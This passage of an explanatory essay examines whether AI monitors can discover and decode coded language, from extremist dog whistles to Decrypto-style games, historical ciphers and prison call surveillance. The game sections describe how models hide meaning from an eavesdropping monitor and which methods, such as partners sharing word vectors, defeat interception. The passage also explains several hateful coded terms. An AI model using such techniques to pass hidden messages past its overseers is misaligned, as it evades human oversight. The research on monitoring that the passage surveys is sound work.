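Another approach is to find posts that resemble known coded posts and search them for new terms. *Using LLMs to discover emerging coded antisemitic hate-speech in extremist social media* (Kikkisetti, Mustafa and colleagues, 2024) is an early version, based on the idea that people who talk in code will invent new code when the old terms can't express what they want to say.

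Kikkisetti and colleagues collected 659 posts from lightly moderated platforms by searching for 16 known antisemitic expressions. They extracted frequent two- and three-word phrases, removed the ones already known, and used a language model to keep those closest in meaning to known antisemitic terms. They also dropped phrases that openly mentioned Jewish topics, since those aren't coded, and left the final judgement to human monitors. But every post contained a known expression, so a group that no longer used any of them would not have appeared in the collection.

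EarShot, the system that Sasse and colleagues built, avoids this limit by moving from known posts to their neighbours. One of its finds on Reddit was "zogbots", from a post about "turning them into good little zogbots". The word comes from "Zionist Occupied Government", or ZOG, an antisemitic conspiracy theory in which Jews secretly control the state. It wasn't on the list of known dog whistles. Sasse and colleagues don't give the route by which EarShot reached it, but it was probably something like this:

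1. EarShot turned every post in the corpus into a vector, using a small model that gives similar vectors to posts with similar meanings.
2. It took the posts that contained a seed term and looked up the most similar other post for each. A post complaining about the supposed Zionist government would be close to one about its mindless followers, even if they had few words in common.
3. A language model read the neighbouring post, with a definition of dog whistles in its prompt, and listed any that it found. "Zogbots" went on the list of candidates.

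EarShot compares whole posts, so it can find a term that appears only once, whereas Word2Vec needs many occurrences of a word. A version that needs less compute replaces the last step with a filter, followed by a simple program that picks out keywords. The filter is either a hate speech classifier or a language model asked whether each neighbouring post contains a dog whistle.

### The FETCH! benchmark

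Sasse and colleagues tested EarShot and the earlier methods on a benchmark they called FETCH!. It has three settings:

- *Reddit*: about 16,000 posts from Kruk and colleagues' dataset, every one of which GPT-4 had labelled as containing a dog whistle.
- *Gab*: about 300,000 posts from a far-right alternative to Twitter, where dog whistles are more common than on most platforms.
- *Twitter*: seven million tweets from 2017 to 2022, one million of which contained a term from Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary.

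In each setting, they gave the methods 20% of the known dog whistles as seeds and hid the other 80%. A method scored a hit when it returned a hidden term that appeared somewhere in the corpus. They used F0.5, which favours precision, because a person would have to check every suggestion. These are the best scores, out of 100:

| F0.5 | Reddit | Gab | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 5.91 | 1.86 | 2.47 |
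| Masked-word methods | 2.03 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| EarShot | 23.29 | 5.70 | 4.63 |

The paper's introduction says that earlier methods scored under 5% in every setting, which isn't quite true of Word2Vec on Reddit, and that EarShot gained 2 to 20 points. Compared with the best earlier method in each setting, EarShot gained about 17 points on Reddit, 4 on Gab and 2 on Twitter.

The masked-word methods did far worse here than on drug slang. Zhu and colleagues' method can output only single tokens from the model's vocabulary, which rules out most phrases. A later version handles phrases, but Sasse and colleagues suspect that its first filter removed the more complex ones.

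EarShot scored low on Twitter, but its versions produced very different results. The best-scoring version suggested so few terms that it found only 1.47% of the hidden ones, with a precision of 10%, or about two correct terms in twenty suggestions. Another version, which prompted Llama 3.1 8B directly, found 60% of the hidden terms, but fewer than one in a hundred of its suggestions were right. A moderation team with plenty of reviewers might still prefer the second version, because the first gives them almost nothing to review.

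On Gab, a higher score didn't mean a better list of coded terms. EarShot's best version scored three times as high as Word2Vec but turned up mostly open slurs, probably because it filtered posts with a hate speech classifier. Word2Vec found subtler terms such as "Baltimore", which some people use as a disparaging reference to black Americans.

The scoring has other oddities. The glossary includes words as common as "Google", "butterfly" and "working class", and Sasse and colleagues found the million tweets by searching for listed terms. Many of those tweets must have used the words innocently, yet a method still got credit for returning those words. But "zogbots" counted as an error because it wasn't on the list, as did "Wakanda", the fictional African country in Marvel's *Black Panther*, which some Gab users wrote in place of a racial slur.

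These results are now mainly of historical interest. Sasse and colleagues used three small open models, Llama 2 13B (2023), Llama 3.1 8B (2024) and Mistral 7B (2024), partly so that others could repeat the work cheaply. They suggested larger models and step-by-step reasoning as ways to improve the results.

The closest evidence on 2026 models comes from Firoozfar and colleagues, who had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 mark coded expressions in social media posts without any seed terms. With the taxonomy of disguises, the models' F1 scores were between 0.65 and 0.69. All three scored above 0.8 on the easier task of deciding whether a post contained code, compared with 0.51 for a Word2Vec method. A monitor could discover terms by having such a model read every post and then counting the expressions it marked.

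But 45% of these posts contained coded language, so the scores can't be compared with those for Twitter. The models also did much worse on 800 of the Chinese restaurant and hotel reviews described earlier, with F1 scores between 0.34 and 0.52 for marking the expressions. They used the same taxonomy, which nobody had adapted to Chinese.

A model may not need to have seen a code before to decode it. Of the 1,737 coded expressions in the English posts, 15% combined two or more familiar kinds of disguise. For example, "161" shortens Anti-Fascist Action to its initials, "AFA", then replaces each letter with its place in the alphabet. A model that knows both methods could work out the meaning. Firoozfar and colleagues say that finding and describing entirely new kinds of disguise remains an open problem.

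### Were the hidden terms new to the models?

The hidden terms in FETCH! were new only in that the methods didn't get them as seeds. All of them were on an existing list. Mendelsohn and colleagues published their glossary in 2023, and Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, so the model may have been trained on it. Even if it wasn't, its training data probably included text in which people used or explained many of the terms. Sasse and colleagues acknowledge that this problem, known as *contamination*, may have inflated the language models' scores.

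Some of EarShot's errors are what we would expect if it relied on memory. Its best versions mostly found older, well-known terms like "Rothschilds", though they also found a few newer ones, such as "genderist". They missed "jogger", which racists began using as code in 2020 after the shooting of Ahmaud Arbery, a black man who was out running. Terms they found that weren't on the list, like "zogbots", are better evidence of discovery, though those could have been in the training data too.

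Researchers can avoid contamination by inventing the code. In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) took 160 tweets, half of them about opioids, that contained words like "smack" and "blues", and replaced each of those words with the name of a Pokémon. No model could have learned from the web that these names referred to opioids. They asked GPT-4 (2023) and three models from 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tweets were about opioids.

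On average, the models found 59% of the opioid tweets, and 98% of the tweets they flagged were about opioids. So they could often recognise an unfamiliar code word from a single tweet. But this was a fairly easy form of detection, because the prompt named the topic and a human reader had already been able to tell what each tweet was about. A monitor trying to discover unlisted terms often doesn't know which topic to ask about, and it has to search far more than 160 tweets. Carpenter and colleagues note that running a commercial model over enough posts to find a rare topic can be prohibitively expensive.

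A second problem, which no benchmark can fully solve, is that measuring recall requires a list of right answers. A code that no outsider has noticed won't be on the list, so missing it doesn't lower a system's score. Planting invented codes solves this only partly, because researchers choose where to put them and how much context to leave. A discovery system's true recall on a real forum is therefore unknown unless members of the group cooperate.

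### How coded terms spread and age

Discovery matters partly because lists don't stay useful for long. The ADL describes an antisemitic phrase about working women that gained traction only in 2025, two years after Mendelsohn and colleagues published their glossary. Existing entries also become less reliable as the public starts using the words.

In *Lexical laundering*, Benzoni (2026) traced how slang from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a large extremist following, goes mainstream but keeps its original meaning for the in-group. The title is Benzoni's name for this process. The study was for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism, and drew on about 305,000 antisemitic posts written on more than 15 platforms between September 2025 and March 2026.

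Some terms hardly spread at all. 4chan accounted for nearly three quarters of the uses of one family of antisemitic compounds, all of which end in a homophobic slur. Benzoni argues that these compounds didn't spread because nobody could pass them off as harmless.

"Gorillion" mocks the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust by replacing it with an absurd number. People used it on forums at a low, steady rate for years. Its use on X (formerly Twitter) rose sharply from October 2023, when the war in Gaza began, while its use on 4chan stayed largely flat. A program that looked only for newly coined words would have missed this rise because the word was already old.

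"Goyslop" became mainstream. "Goy" is a Hebrew and Yiddish word for a non-Jew, and the term comes from a conspiracy theory that Jewish elites feed people unhealthy processed food to weaken them. People used it almost entirely on forums through 2023, but its use surged on X and other platforms from late 2025. One health and wellness creator used it in 37 videos in six months. James Fishback, a candidate for governor of Florida, used it to describe school cafeteria food at a campaign event. When challenged, he first claimed not to know what it meant, then said it was funny. He denies being antisemitic.

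By this stage, a reader can infer little about a person from their use of the word alone. Some people mean the conspiracy theory, and others just mean junk food. On X, people now also apply it to reality television and gambling apps. A monitor that flagged every use would have been mostly right in 2022 but would wrongly flag many people in 2026.

The ending "-maxxing", as in the Incels word "looksmaxxing", has spread furthest into general use. Influencers turned it into slang for self-improvement, and Google searches for "maxxing" were negligible until 2023 and peaked in early 2026. Extremists have since started adding the ending to their own words, so a once-coded form that now looks harmless can become part of a new code.

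Benzoni argues that moderation systems that compare meanings will fail on such terms, because a word like "goyslop" now appears in ordinary talk about food. If so, Word2Vec and EarShot's search for similar posts would have the same weakness. But Benzoni doesn't report a test of this, and a language model that reads the whole post might still recognize the conspiracy theory when the writer makes it clear.

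Benzoni recommends tracking how words move between platforms as well as the words themselves. A monitor could follow accounts active on both fringe and mainstream platforms, or look for old forum words that suddenly become popular elsewhere. LISTN-C uses similar information about people and time, but it looks for words that set a community apart rather than words that are spreading beyond it. Benzoni traced terms that researchers already knew, so the study can't show how many unknown terms this approach would find. The comparisons between platforms are also rough because some platforms share much more data than others.

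The study also shows that matches from even a carefully maintained list need a lot of checking. ISD had developed its roughly 1,000 keywords over years, but only 30% to 50% of the posts they matched were relevant, and a language model had to filter out the rest.

A list entry may stay accurate longer inside the group that coined the term. De Kock found that the use of in-group words on Reddit changed less from month to month than the use of ordinary words of similar frequency, perhaps because members want to show that they can use them correctly. An entry for "goyslop" could remain accurate for 4chan long after it becomes misleading for nutrition videos. To stay useful, a list would have to record where and when each term is coded, as well as what it means.

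## Can a model break a private word code by watching it in use?

When two people invent a code for themselves, a monitor has only their messages and whatever it can see of what they did next, without a glossary or a forum full of examples to consult. The board game *Decrypto* is a controlled version of this problem. Two partners share four secret words and exchange hints about them in public, while an opponent who doesn't know the words tries to work out what each hint refers to. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) turns a three-player version of the game into a test for language models.

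### How the game works

Alice and Bob share a numbered list of keywords, such as 1 star, 2 jazz, 3 thunder, 4 plane, which Eve never sees. In each round, Alice draws a code of three different digits and gives a hint to the keyword for each digit, in order. Bob and Eve separately guess the code, and then everyone sees the answer, so Eve learns which hint went with which number. Eve wins if she guesses two codes correctly or if Bob gets two wrong. Alice and Bob win if they get through eight rounds without either happening.

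Suppose the first code is 2-3-4 and Alice's hints are "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob can match them to jazz, thunder and plane. Eve has no earlier hints to compare them with, so she can only guess one of the 24 possible codes (4 × 3 × 2). Once she sees the answer, she can write "bass" under 2, "Zeus" under 3 and "takeoff" under 4.

Suppose the next hints are "lightning", "pilot" and "fusion". Lightning goes with Zeus and pilot with takeoff, so the code probably starts with 3-4. The last digit must then be 1 or 2, so Eve has narrowed 24 possible codes to two likely ones without knowing any of the keywords. Even Bob might hesitate over "fusion", because it could mean the nuclear fusion that powers stars or the style of music called jazz fusion.

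A more careful Alice would connect her hints to the keywords in new ways. For the code 4-1-3, Lupu and colleagues suggest "two", "clone" and "AC/DC". Bob should connect "two" with the two dimensions of a geometric plane, "clone" with the website GitHub, where programmers can "clone" or "star" a project, and "AC/DC" with the band's song "Thunderstruck". Nothing about "takeoff" suggests "two", and Eve might put a rock band under "bass". But these hints depend on what Bob knows. Lupu and colleagues also meant "clone" to suggest the clone troopers in *Star Wars*, in case Bob had never used GitHub.

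Alice's job gets harder as the game goes on. By the eighth round, Eve has 21 old hints to compare with the new ones, or about five per keyword.

The rules require hints to refer to a keyword's meaning and rely on public knowledge, so Alice and Bob can't agree beforehand that "Tuesday" will stand for "plane". The game therefore tests only codes whose key an outsider could infer from use. Eve also sees the right answer after every message, which real monitors rarely do.

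### An earlier test with Chinese games

Xu and colleagues had already used the game in 2021. Their dataset, DogWhistle, contains about 288,000 hints, such as "hand waving" for "taxi", from about 12,000 games that people played on a Chinese website. Everyone in the game knows that the hints are coded, so despite the dataset's name, they aren't dog whistles in the usual sense.

In one task, an insider had to match a hint to one of the four keywords. In the other, an outsider who couldn't see the keywords had to match a hint to one of four lists of earlier hints.

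| Hints matched correctly | Insider | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| People | 88.9% | 43.1% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge (2020), the best language model | 76.1% | 34.6% |
| Best word vectors | 56.2% | 31.4% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Humans and models both did much worse without the keywords. Even after training on nearly 77,000 rounds, ALBERT beat random guessing by less than ten points as an outsider. Some of the language models' mistakes came from gaps in their knowledge. For example, one player used "Dancing Pallbearers" as a hint for "Grim Reaper", but that meme spread after the models came out. The models are now obsolete, but the human score still gives a rough idea of how hard the outsider's task is.

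### Ten human games, replayed

For the 2025 benchmark, Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games in which pairs of people played against Llama 3.1 70B as Eve. They then gave the same hints to other models and counted how many codes each intercepted. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Eve | Interceptions | Games the human pairs won |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 15.0 | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking (2025) | 14.0 | 20% |
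| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (2025) | 10.7 | 30% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 10.0 | 37% |
| GloVe | 9.0 | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 8.3 | 47% |
| Word2Vec | 8.0 | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 6.3 | 47% |

GloVe is a word-vector method similar to Word2Vec. The programs using these vectors averaged the vectors of the earlier hints for each number and assigned the new hints to the numbers they fitted best, without reasoning about the game. They did about as well as Llama 3.1 70B, so an interceptor can make fairly good guesses from simple word association. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude, which reason in writing before they answer, did much better.

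DeepSeek-R1 intercepted roughly one code in four over games totaling about 63 rounds. Random guessing would have produced three or four interceptions in total. DeepSeek-R1 was the best interceptor and did clearly better than chance, but it still failed to intercept most of the humans' messages.

The win rates are less informative, because Eve needs two interceptions in the same game to win it. The human pairs won two of ten games against both GloVe and DeepSeek-R1, although GloVe made six fewer interceptions. Ten games is also a small sample. No people played Eve, so we can't tell whether the best models were better interceptors than humans.

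Lupu and colleagues also used these games to test models as Bob, giving them the keywords. The human Bobs had made 11 mistakes. Claude 3.7 averaged 12.7, GPT-4o 17.3 and DeepSeek-R1 18.7. Twenty mistakes would have meant losing every game through misunderstanding. DeepSeek-R1 made the most mistakes of the three models, even though it was the best at intercepting people's hints. A monitoring model can therefore have the whole key and still misread messages that people wrote for each other.

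### Partners with the same associations

The hardest pairs to intercept consisted of two word-vector programs that used the same vectors. The program playing Alice picked each hint at random from the words closest to the keyword, and dropped any hint that was closer to another keyword. The program playing Bob matched each hint to the closest keyword, which was always the right one because both programs used the same vectors.

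Alice could therefore use remote associations. In GloVe, the 50th closest hint word to "fire" is "oil". A partner with GloVe's vectors will understand that hint, but in Word2Vec "oil" isn't among the 1,000 closest. The more words Alice could choose from, the harder her hints were to intercept. But when Alice and Bob had different vectors, most games ended in misunderstanding once she was choosing from more than 128 words per keyword.

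In effect, the shared vectors were part of the key. Interceptors that also used word vectors had the same difficulty, because they didn't have the keywords and could only compare remote hints with each other. Even when the programs could choose from only 16 words per keyword, they outplayed every pair of language models in the test.

The experiments on private names showed that people who have talked a lot with each other develop a similar advantage. Lupu and colleagues saw no such benefit between two copies of the same language model in the models they tested, although it might be expected.

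### Why models were worse at hiding meaning

When language models played all three roles, Eve won the great majority of games. Human pairs did much better against the same interceptors, so the game itself isn't the reason. Prompting probably isn't either, because Lupu and colleagues tried 625 combinations of prompts on the two Llama models and found that the wording made little difference.

The two jobs aren't equally hard. Eve only has to compare new hints with old ones, while Alice has to find words that work for Bob and fail for Eve. Lupu and colleagues write the value of a hint to Alice as

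U = β log P(face value) + ε log(1 − P(Eve))

Here P(face value) is the probability that a listener who has the keywords and takes the hints at face value will recover the code, and P(Eve) is the probability that Eve will. The weights β and ε reflect how harmful a misunderstanding and an interception would be in that round. In the eighth round, for example, a first interception carries no penalty, so ε is zero. To choose well, Alice needs a good estimate of P(Eve), so she has to work out how the hints look to someone without the keywords.

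Bob needs that estimate too. In the "fusion" example, both jazz and star fit at face value. Suppose Eve has seen "bass" under 2 and would choose 2 (jazz) with 70% probability and 1 (star) with 30%. A careful Alice would avoid a hint that Eve is likely to get right, so Bob should lean towards star. With all the constants in the formula set to one, he weights each answer by the probability that Eve would miss it, which gives star 70% and jazz 30%.

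The models were bad at taking Eve's point of view. When Lupu and colleagues asked them, as Alice, to predict Eve's guess, all but one predicted that she would get the code right in nearly every round, including the first, when she has a 1 in 24 chance. She actually got it right about 52% of the time. Emphasising in the prompt that Eve did not know the keywords made no difference. Only Llama 3.1 70B pointed out that she would have to guess at random, while newer reasoning models, including Claude 3.7, did not. If the models did expect Eve to succeed, they should have chosen different hints.

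Codes written by models of this generation are therefore a poor substitute for codes written by people. A monitor that did well against model-written codes might do considerably worse against human users.

### Newer models in similar games

Nobody appears to have published Decrypto results for models from 2026, but newer models have played related games. In *The Chameleon*, every player knows a secret word except one, the chameleon, who sees only a list of possible words. Each player says one word meant to show that they know the secret without giving it away. The players then vote on who the chameleon is. A chameleon who is caught can still win by naming the secret word.

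Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, ran this game with four players and 16 possible words. When GPT-5 played every role, the group caught the chameleon 64% of the time but never won, because the chameleon always worked out the secret. The group would have won 23% of games by ignoring the secret and always accusing whoever spoke first, since this would catch the chameleon a quarter of the time and the chameleon would then name the wrong word 15 times out of 16.

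Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SNEAK*, tested still newer models on a single hint. A model saw a list of up to 12 words and had to hint at one of them. An ally who knew the secret word had to pick the real hint out from among five decoys, and an outsider had to guess the word from the hint. "Rabbit" is a good hint for "hat" because someone who knows the word will think of a magician. In the table, 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

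| Who wrote the hint | Ally's success | Outsider's success |
|---|---|---|
| People | 91 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 88 | 69 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 63 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 15 | 12 |

Claude's hints were nearly as useful to the ally as people's hints, but they gave away far more to the outsider. Gemini's hints gave away little, mostly because neither the ally nor the outsider could get much from them. Some prompting methods made models' hints harder for the outsider to understand, but usually less useful to the ally too.

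The allies and outsiders in the main test were older language models, so a stronger outsider might have guessed more, including from people's hints. Lupu and colleagues had expected hiding to improve as models did. These two studies suggest that hiding was still weak in early 2026. They don't cover the much stronger models released that autumn or measure how well newer models would intercept human codes.

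### What an eavesdropper learns from repetition

*Bayes' rule* is a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change someone's belief. For an eavesdropper who is considering a possible meaning m and has seen evidence e, it is

P(m | e) = P(e | m) × P(m) / P(e)

P(m) is how likely the meaning seemed before the evidence, and P(e | m) is how likely the evidence would be if that meaning were correct. Lupu and colleagues use the same rule to describe how Bob should interpret hints. For comparing two explanations, it is easier to use odds:

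new odds = old odds × P(e | explanation A) / P(e | explanation B)

Suppose an eavesdropper hears someone ask, "How's your cousin?" and puts the odds that this is a request for a delivery at 1 to 99. Deliveries happen on 10% of nights anyway, but if the question is a request, a delivery follows 90% of the time. Each time a delivery follows the question, the odds that it is a request multiply by 0.9/0.1, or nine.

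| Times a delivery followed | Odds that the question is a request | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| 2 | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| 3 | 729 to 99 | 88% |
| 4 | 6,561 to 99 | 99% |

Four repetitions are enough to make an outlandish idea nearly certain. If the question came up one night and no delivery followed, the odds would fall by a factor of nine, cancelling out one success.

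The calculation assumes that nothing else links the question to the deliveries. If the two people always talk on Fridays and the van always comes on Fridays, the pattern is much weaker evidence. Starting odds of 1 to 99 would also be far too high if a monitor had searched thousands of phrases and picked this one because deliveries happened to follow it.

Eve does much the same in Decrypto, but the game reveals the answer to her after every round. A real monitor has to find the deliveries itself, and it may not be able to see them.

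### A phrase that appears only once

Suppose the two people who agreed face to face on the meaning of "lovely weather" tossed a coin to choose between "go ahead" and "call it off". An eavesdropper thinks there is a 70% chance that the plan will go ahead, and then hears one of them say "lovely weather".

Because of the coin toss, the phrase is equally likely whether the plan is on or off, so the ratio in Bayes' rule is one and the eavesdropper's estimate stays at 70%. It would stay there even if the eavesdropper knew about the coin toss but not how it landed.

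Karabag and colleagues' analysis of *The Chameleon* includes the same limit. If the players choose their words in the same way whatever the secret word is, the chameleon has a 1 in K chance of naming it, where K is the number of possible secret words. With 16 possible secret words, that is about 6%. This holds even if the chameleon knows exactly how the others choose.

A better model can't overcome this limit, because the message doesn't contain the missing information. But it could start from a better estimate than 70% if it had more information about the people or how such plans usually turn out.

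But most people don't choose their codes by tossing a coin. They might well prefer a cheerful phrase for good news. If they were twice as likely to pick "lovely weather" for "go ahead" as for "call it off", hearing it would raise the estimated chance that they meant "go ahead" from 70% to 82%. Similarly, outsiders could often guess what the private names in the tangram games referred to, because the names somewhat resembled the figures. A more capable model might judge such preferences better, but it would still have a substantial chance of error.

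To do better, the monitor needs more evidence, such as an earlier use of the phrase, a message to somebody else or a confession. If the plan goes ahead, it will show what "lovely weather" meant, but too late for the monitor to act on it. If the two people never use the phrase again, knowing its meaning won't help the monitor with their next message either.

### Why AI could solve centuries-old ciphers

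In autumn 2026, people used AI to read dozens of historical messages whose keys were lost. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers. He said that AI had solved most of the list since mid-September, according to an October AFP report in The Straits Times, *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). These results are consistent with the limit on one-off phrases because the historical messages contained far more evidence.

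The best-documented case is an enciphered letter sent in 1809 to Marmont, a French general stationed in Dalmatia. *Breaking the Marmont Cipher, 1809* (Church, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra deciphered it in about six hours from one scanned image. Church, an AI engineer, had never broken a cipher before.

The letter is mostly a cipher, but some of its signs stand for whole words, as in a code. Common letters have several different signs, so simply counting the signs doesn't reveal which letter each one stands for. GPT-6 Astra solved it roughly as follows:

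1. It transcribed the image and worked out which hand-drawn marks were the same sign. The letter turned out to contain 1,300 signs, 155 of them different.
2. It filled in 33 letter values that a historian, Daniel Tant, had already published. These accounted for 435 of the 1,300 signs.
3. It ran a search program that tried different letters for the remaining signs and scored each attempt by how closely it resembled French. The statistics for this came from Hugo, Dumas and Marmont's own memoirs.
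4. It looked for signs that kept spoiling otherwise good French and tested whether they stood for whole words. Twenty-nine of them did, including the signs for "vous" and "général".
5. It checked each proposed value against every other place where the sign appeared.

The length of the letter made this possible. Each sign appears about eight times on average, so a wrong value that happens to fit in one place will usually produce nonsense in another. No rule linked the signs for whole words to their meanings, just as no rule links "lovely weather" to "go ahead", but the surrounding French showed what they had to mean.

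The solver also knew which language to expect, because the first line of the letter and one word in the middle are in plain French. The deciphered text also fits the historical record. On 16 March 1809, Napoleon ordered his stepson Eugène to write to Marmont in cipher and explain where every French and allied army stood, and the letter gives troop positions that match the war that followed.

In Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, Church argues that a wrong key would have essentially no chance of producing coherent, historically consistent text. That is a good argument for a letter of 1,300 signs, but it doesn't work for a code phrase like "lovely weather", which could sensibly mean either "go ahead" or "call it off".

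Some of these ciphers had also stayed unsolved simply because few people had tried. Church told AFP that historians usually have more important problems, and that AI mainly brings persistence. Without digital tools, extracting the information already in the Marmont letter might have taken weeks. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, similarly attributes another solution, by Claude Fable 5.1, to AI being good at tasks that involve a lot of searching and testing.

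That cipher was only two lines of numbers, and the shorter a text is, the more keys will turn it into something readable. The person who prompted Claude was aware of this problem. On the blog of Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, they describe telling Claude to avoid ciphers that could support many plausible answers. One of the first comments on Schneier's post links to an attempted refutation.

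Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years, because there is less relevant data to help AI with them.

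## How often do monitors see a code that is not there?

When coded messages are rare, even a monitor with a low false-positive rate can be wrong about most of the messages it flags. Suppose a monitor reads a million messages, of which 100 are coded. It catches 90% of the coded messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Since 1% of the 999,900 uncoded messages is 9,999, the monitor raises 10,089 flags, and only 90 of them are right, a precision of 0.9%.

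Precision depends on recall (r), the base rate (b) and the *false-alarm rate* (f), which is the share of uncoded messages that the monitor flags:

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

The monitor in this table always catches 90% of the coded messages.

| Coded messages per million | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
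| 100 | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

Better recall barely improves precision when codes are this rare. A monitor that caught all 100 coded messages, with the same 1% false-alarm rate, would still have a precision of only 1%. The original monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.009%, or nine in every 100,000 innocent messages, for half of its flags to be right.

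Benchmarks usually contain a far higher share of coded messages than real life does, so precision is higher on them than it would be in use. In the set of Chinese reviews where 12% were coded, GPT-5 mini had a precision of 0.69, which means it flagged about 5% of the uncoded reviews. Among ordinary restaurant reviews, where 0.35% are coded, the same model with the same error rates would have a precision of between 0.05 and 0.06. Its false positive rate might be lower on ordinary reviews, but it would have to be far lower for precision to reach 0.69.

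False alarms also add up for each person. If every innocent message has an independent 1% risk of being flagged, someone who sends 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice the risks aren't independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes on similar wording. As a result, some people will trigger false alarms repeatedly while others never will.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

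People whose everyday speech looks like code are most at risk of being wrongly flagged. Groups use special vocabulary to joke and to show that they belong, as well as to hide things, often using the same words. Someone who writes "looksmaxxing" could be a regular on an Incels forum or a teenager who has just joined a gym.

Telling a model where a message comes from can make it too suspicious. This probably happened when example posts from extremist forums lowered most models' precision. The source is evidence, since coded messages are more common in some places than others, but it can't help a monitor decide which messages from the same forum are coded.

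Reclaimed slurs are a good test of whether models can tell friendly in-group speech from hostile speech. Members of a group sometimes use an insult for that group among themselves, out of pride or affection. A reclaimed slur is nearly the opposite of a dog whistle, because outsiders hear hostility where members hear none.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (for gay men) and the b-word (for women). At least five people from the relevant community labelled each post. They had to assume that the writer belonged to the group and say whether the slur was reclaimed. By majority vote, about 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed way.

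They gave the posts to four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and to four systems designed for moderation: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. Most of these date from 2024. For comparison, they also tested Perspective API, the older toxicity scorer that gave coded hate lower scores than open hate.

Chance and Chang measured agreement with the community's labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Across the three slurs together, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. They did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, where nearly all scored below zero and the best, Llama 3.1, reached 0.04. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, and only with a prompt that defined reclaimed and derogatory use.

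WildGuard did worst, flagging every reclaimed post as harmful. Its developers built it mainly to judge what people ask chatbots, and Chance and Chang had to count its "harmful" verdicts as "derogatory", so the result doesn't mean that it fails at its intended job. The result is still a reason for caution, because platforms increasingly reuse such systems for purposes their developers didn't intend.

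The systems missed real abuse too. Omni-Moderation gave scores near zero for hate to many derogatory posts containing the b-word.

The definitions helped some models and hurt others. Llama 3.1 got worse, and most of the labels it changed had been right. ShieldGemma's F1 score for recognising reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64 when its policy included a sentence allowing reclaimed language. But its average estimated probability of a violation fell for derogatory posts (by 0.06) as well as reclaimed ones (by 0.13), so it also became more likely to miss abuse.

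The annotators were judging what a member of the group would mean, but the basic prompt didn't mention the writer to the models. The fuller prompt included an instruction to assume membership, so some of the gains may have come from that and not from the definitions. A monitor in real use rarely knows who the writer is, so the basic prompt is more realistic. Newer models may well read the posts better, but many short posts don't contain the information a reader would need.

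Dialect can cause false alarms as well. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites earlier research in which harmful-content detectors flagged African American English disproportionately, even when the text didn't mention race. Training data also contains little of the dialect, partly because developers' quality and toxicity filters remove it. In one study the paper cites, the dialect made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets.

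Haq and Saldías collected more than 24,000 responses from two open models from 2025, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to prompts about gender, race, religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user said he was black, but they hardly ever refused requests written in African American English. The experiment tested how chatbots answer people, not how monitors judge them, and Haq and Saldías wrote the dialect prompts with a model's help instead of collecting them from native speakers. Still, the results suggest that developers can't check a monitor for dialect bias just by adding a line about the speaker's race.

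### Prison calls and traders' chats

Companies already sell AI monitors for conversations where people have strong reasons to speak guardedly. Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring* describes a language model from Securus, an American prison phone company. Kevin Elder of Securus told MIT Technology Review that the model could be used "to detect and understand when crimes are being thought about or contemplated".

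Codes are hard to detect on a prison phone line because so much innocent talk there is about crime. People awaiting trial discuss the charges against them, and prisoners talk about what other inmates did. Families who have talked for years also have private names for people and places, just as the players of the tangram games had private names after six rounds. They know the prison is recording, so they may be vague about money or illness just to keep those matters private.

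Elder's description does not include how many ordinary calls the model would flag. To work out what share of the flags would be right, a prison would need that figure and an estimate of how many calls are about planned crimes.

Prisoners know their calls are recorded, but they probably don't know the calls could help train a model, and the phone is often their only way to talk to their families. Bianca Tylek, who runs the prison rights group Worth Rises, objects that Securus charges prisoners for the calls while collecting their data.

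Another company, LEO Technologies, launched a product in July 2026 that identifies who is speaking. Its main purpose is to catch prisoners who make calls with somebody else's PIN, so it monitors voices, not codes. Stan (2026) points out in *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers* that the company promises in its press release that qualified staff will review every finding, while on its product page it invites agencies to upload any voice sample and search for it across all conversations. Such a search can also find people outside prison who answer the calls.

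The sheriff's office in Orleans Parish, Louisiana, also plans to have AI monitor jail inmates' phone calls, according to WRNO's *OPSO To Use AI System At Jail To Monitor Inmates' Communications* (2026).

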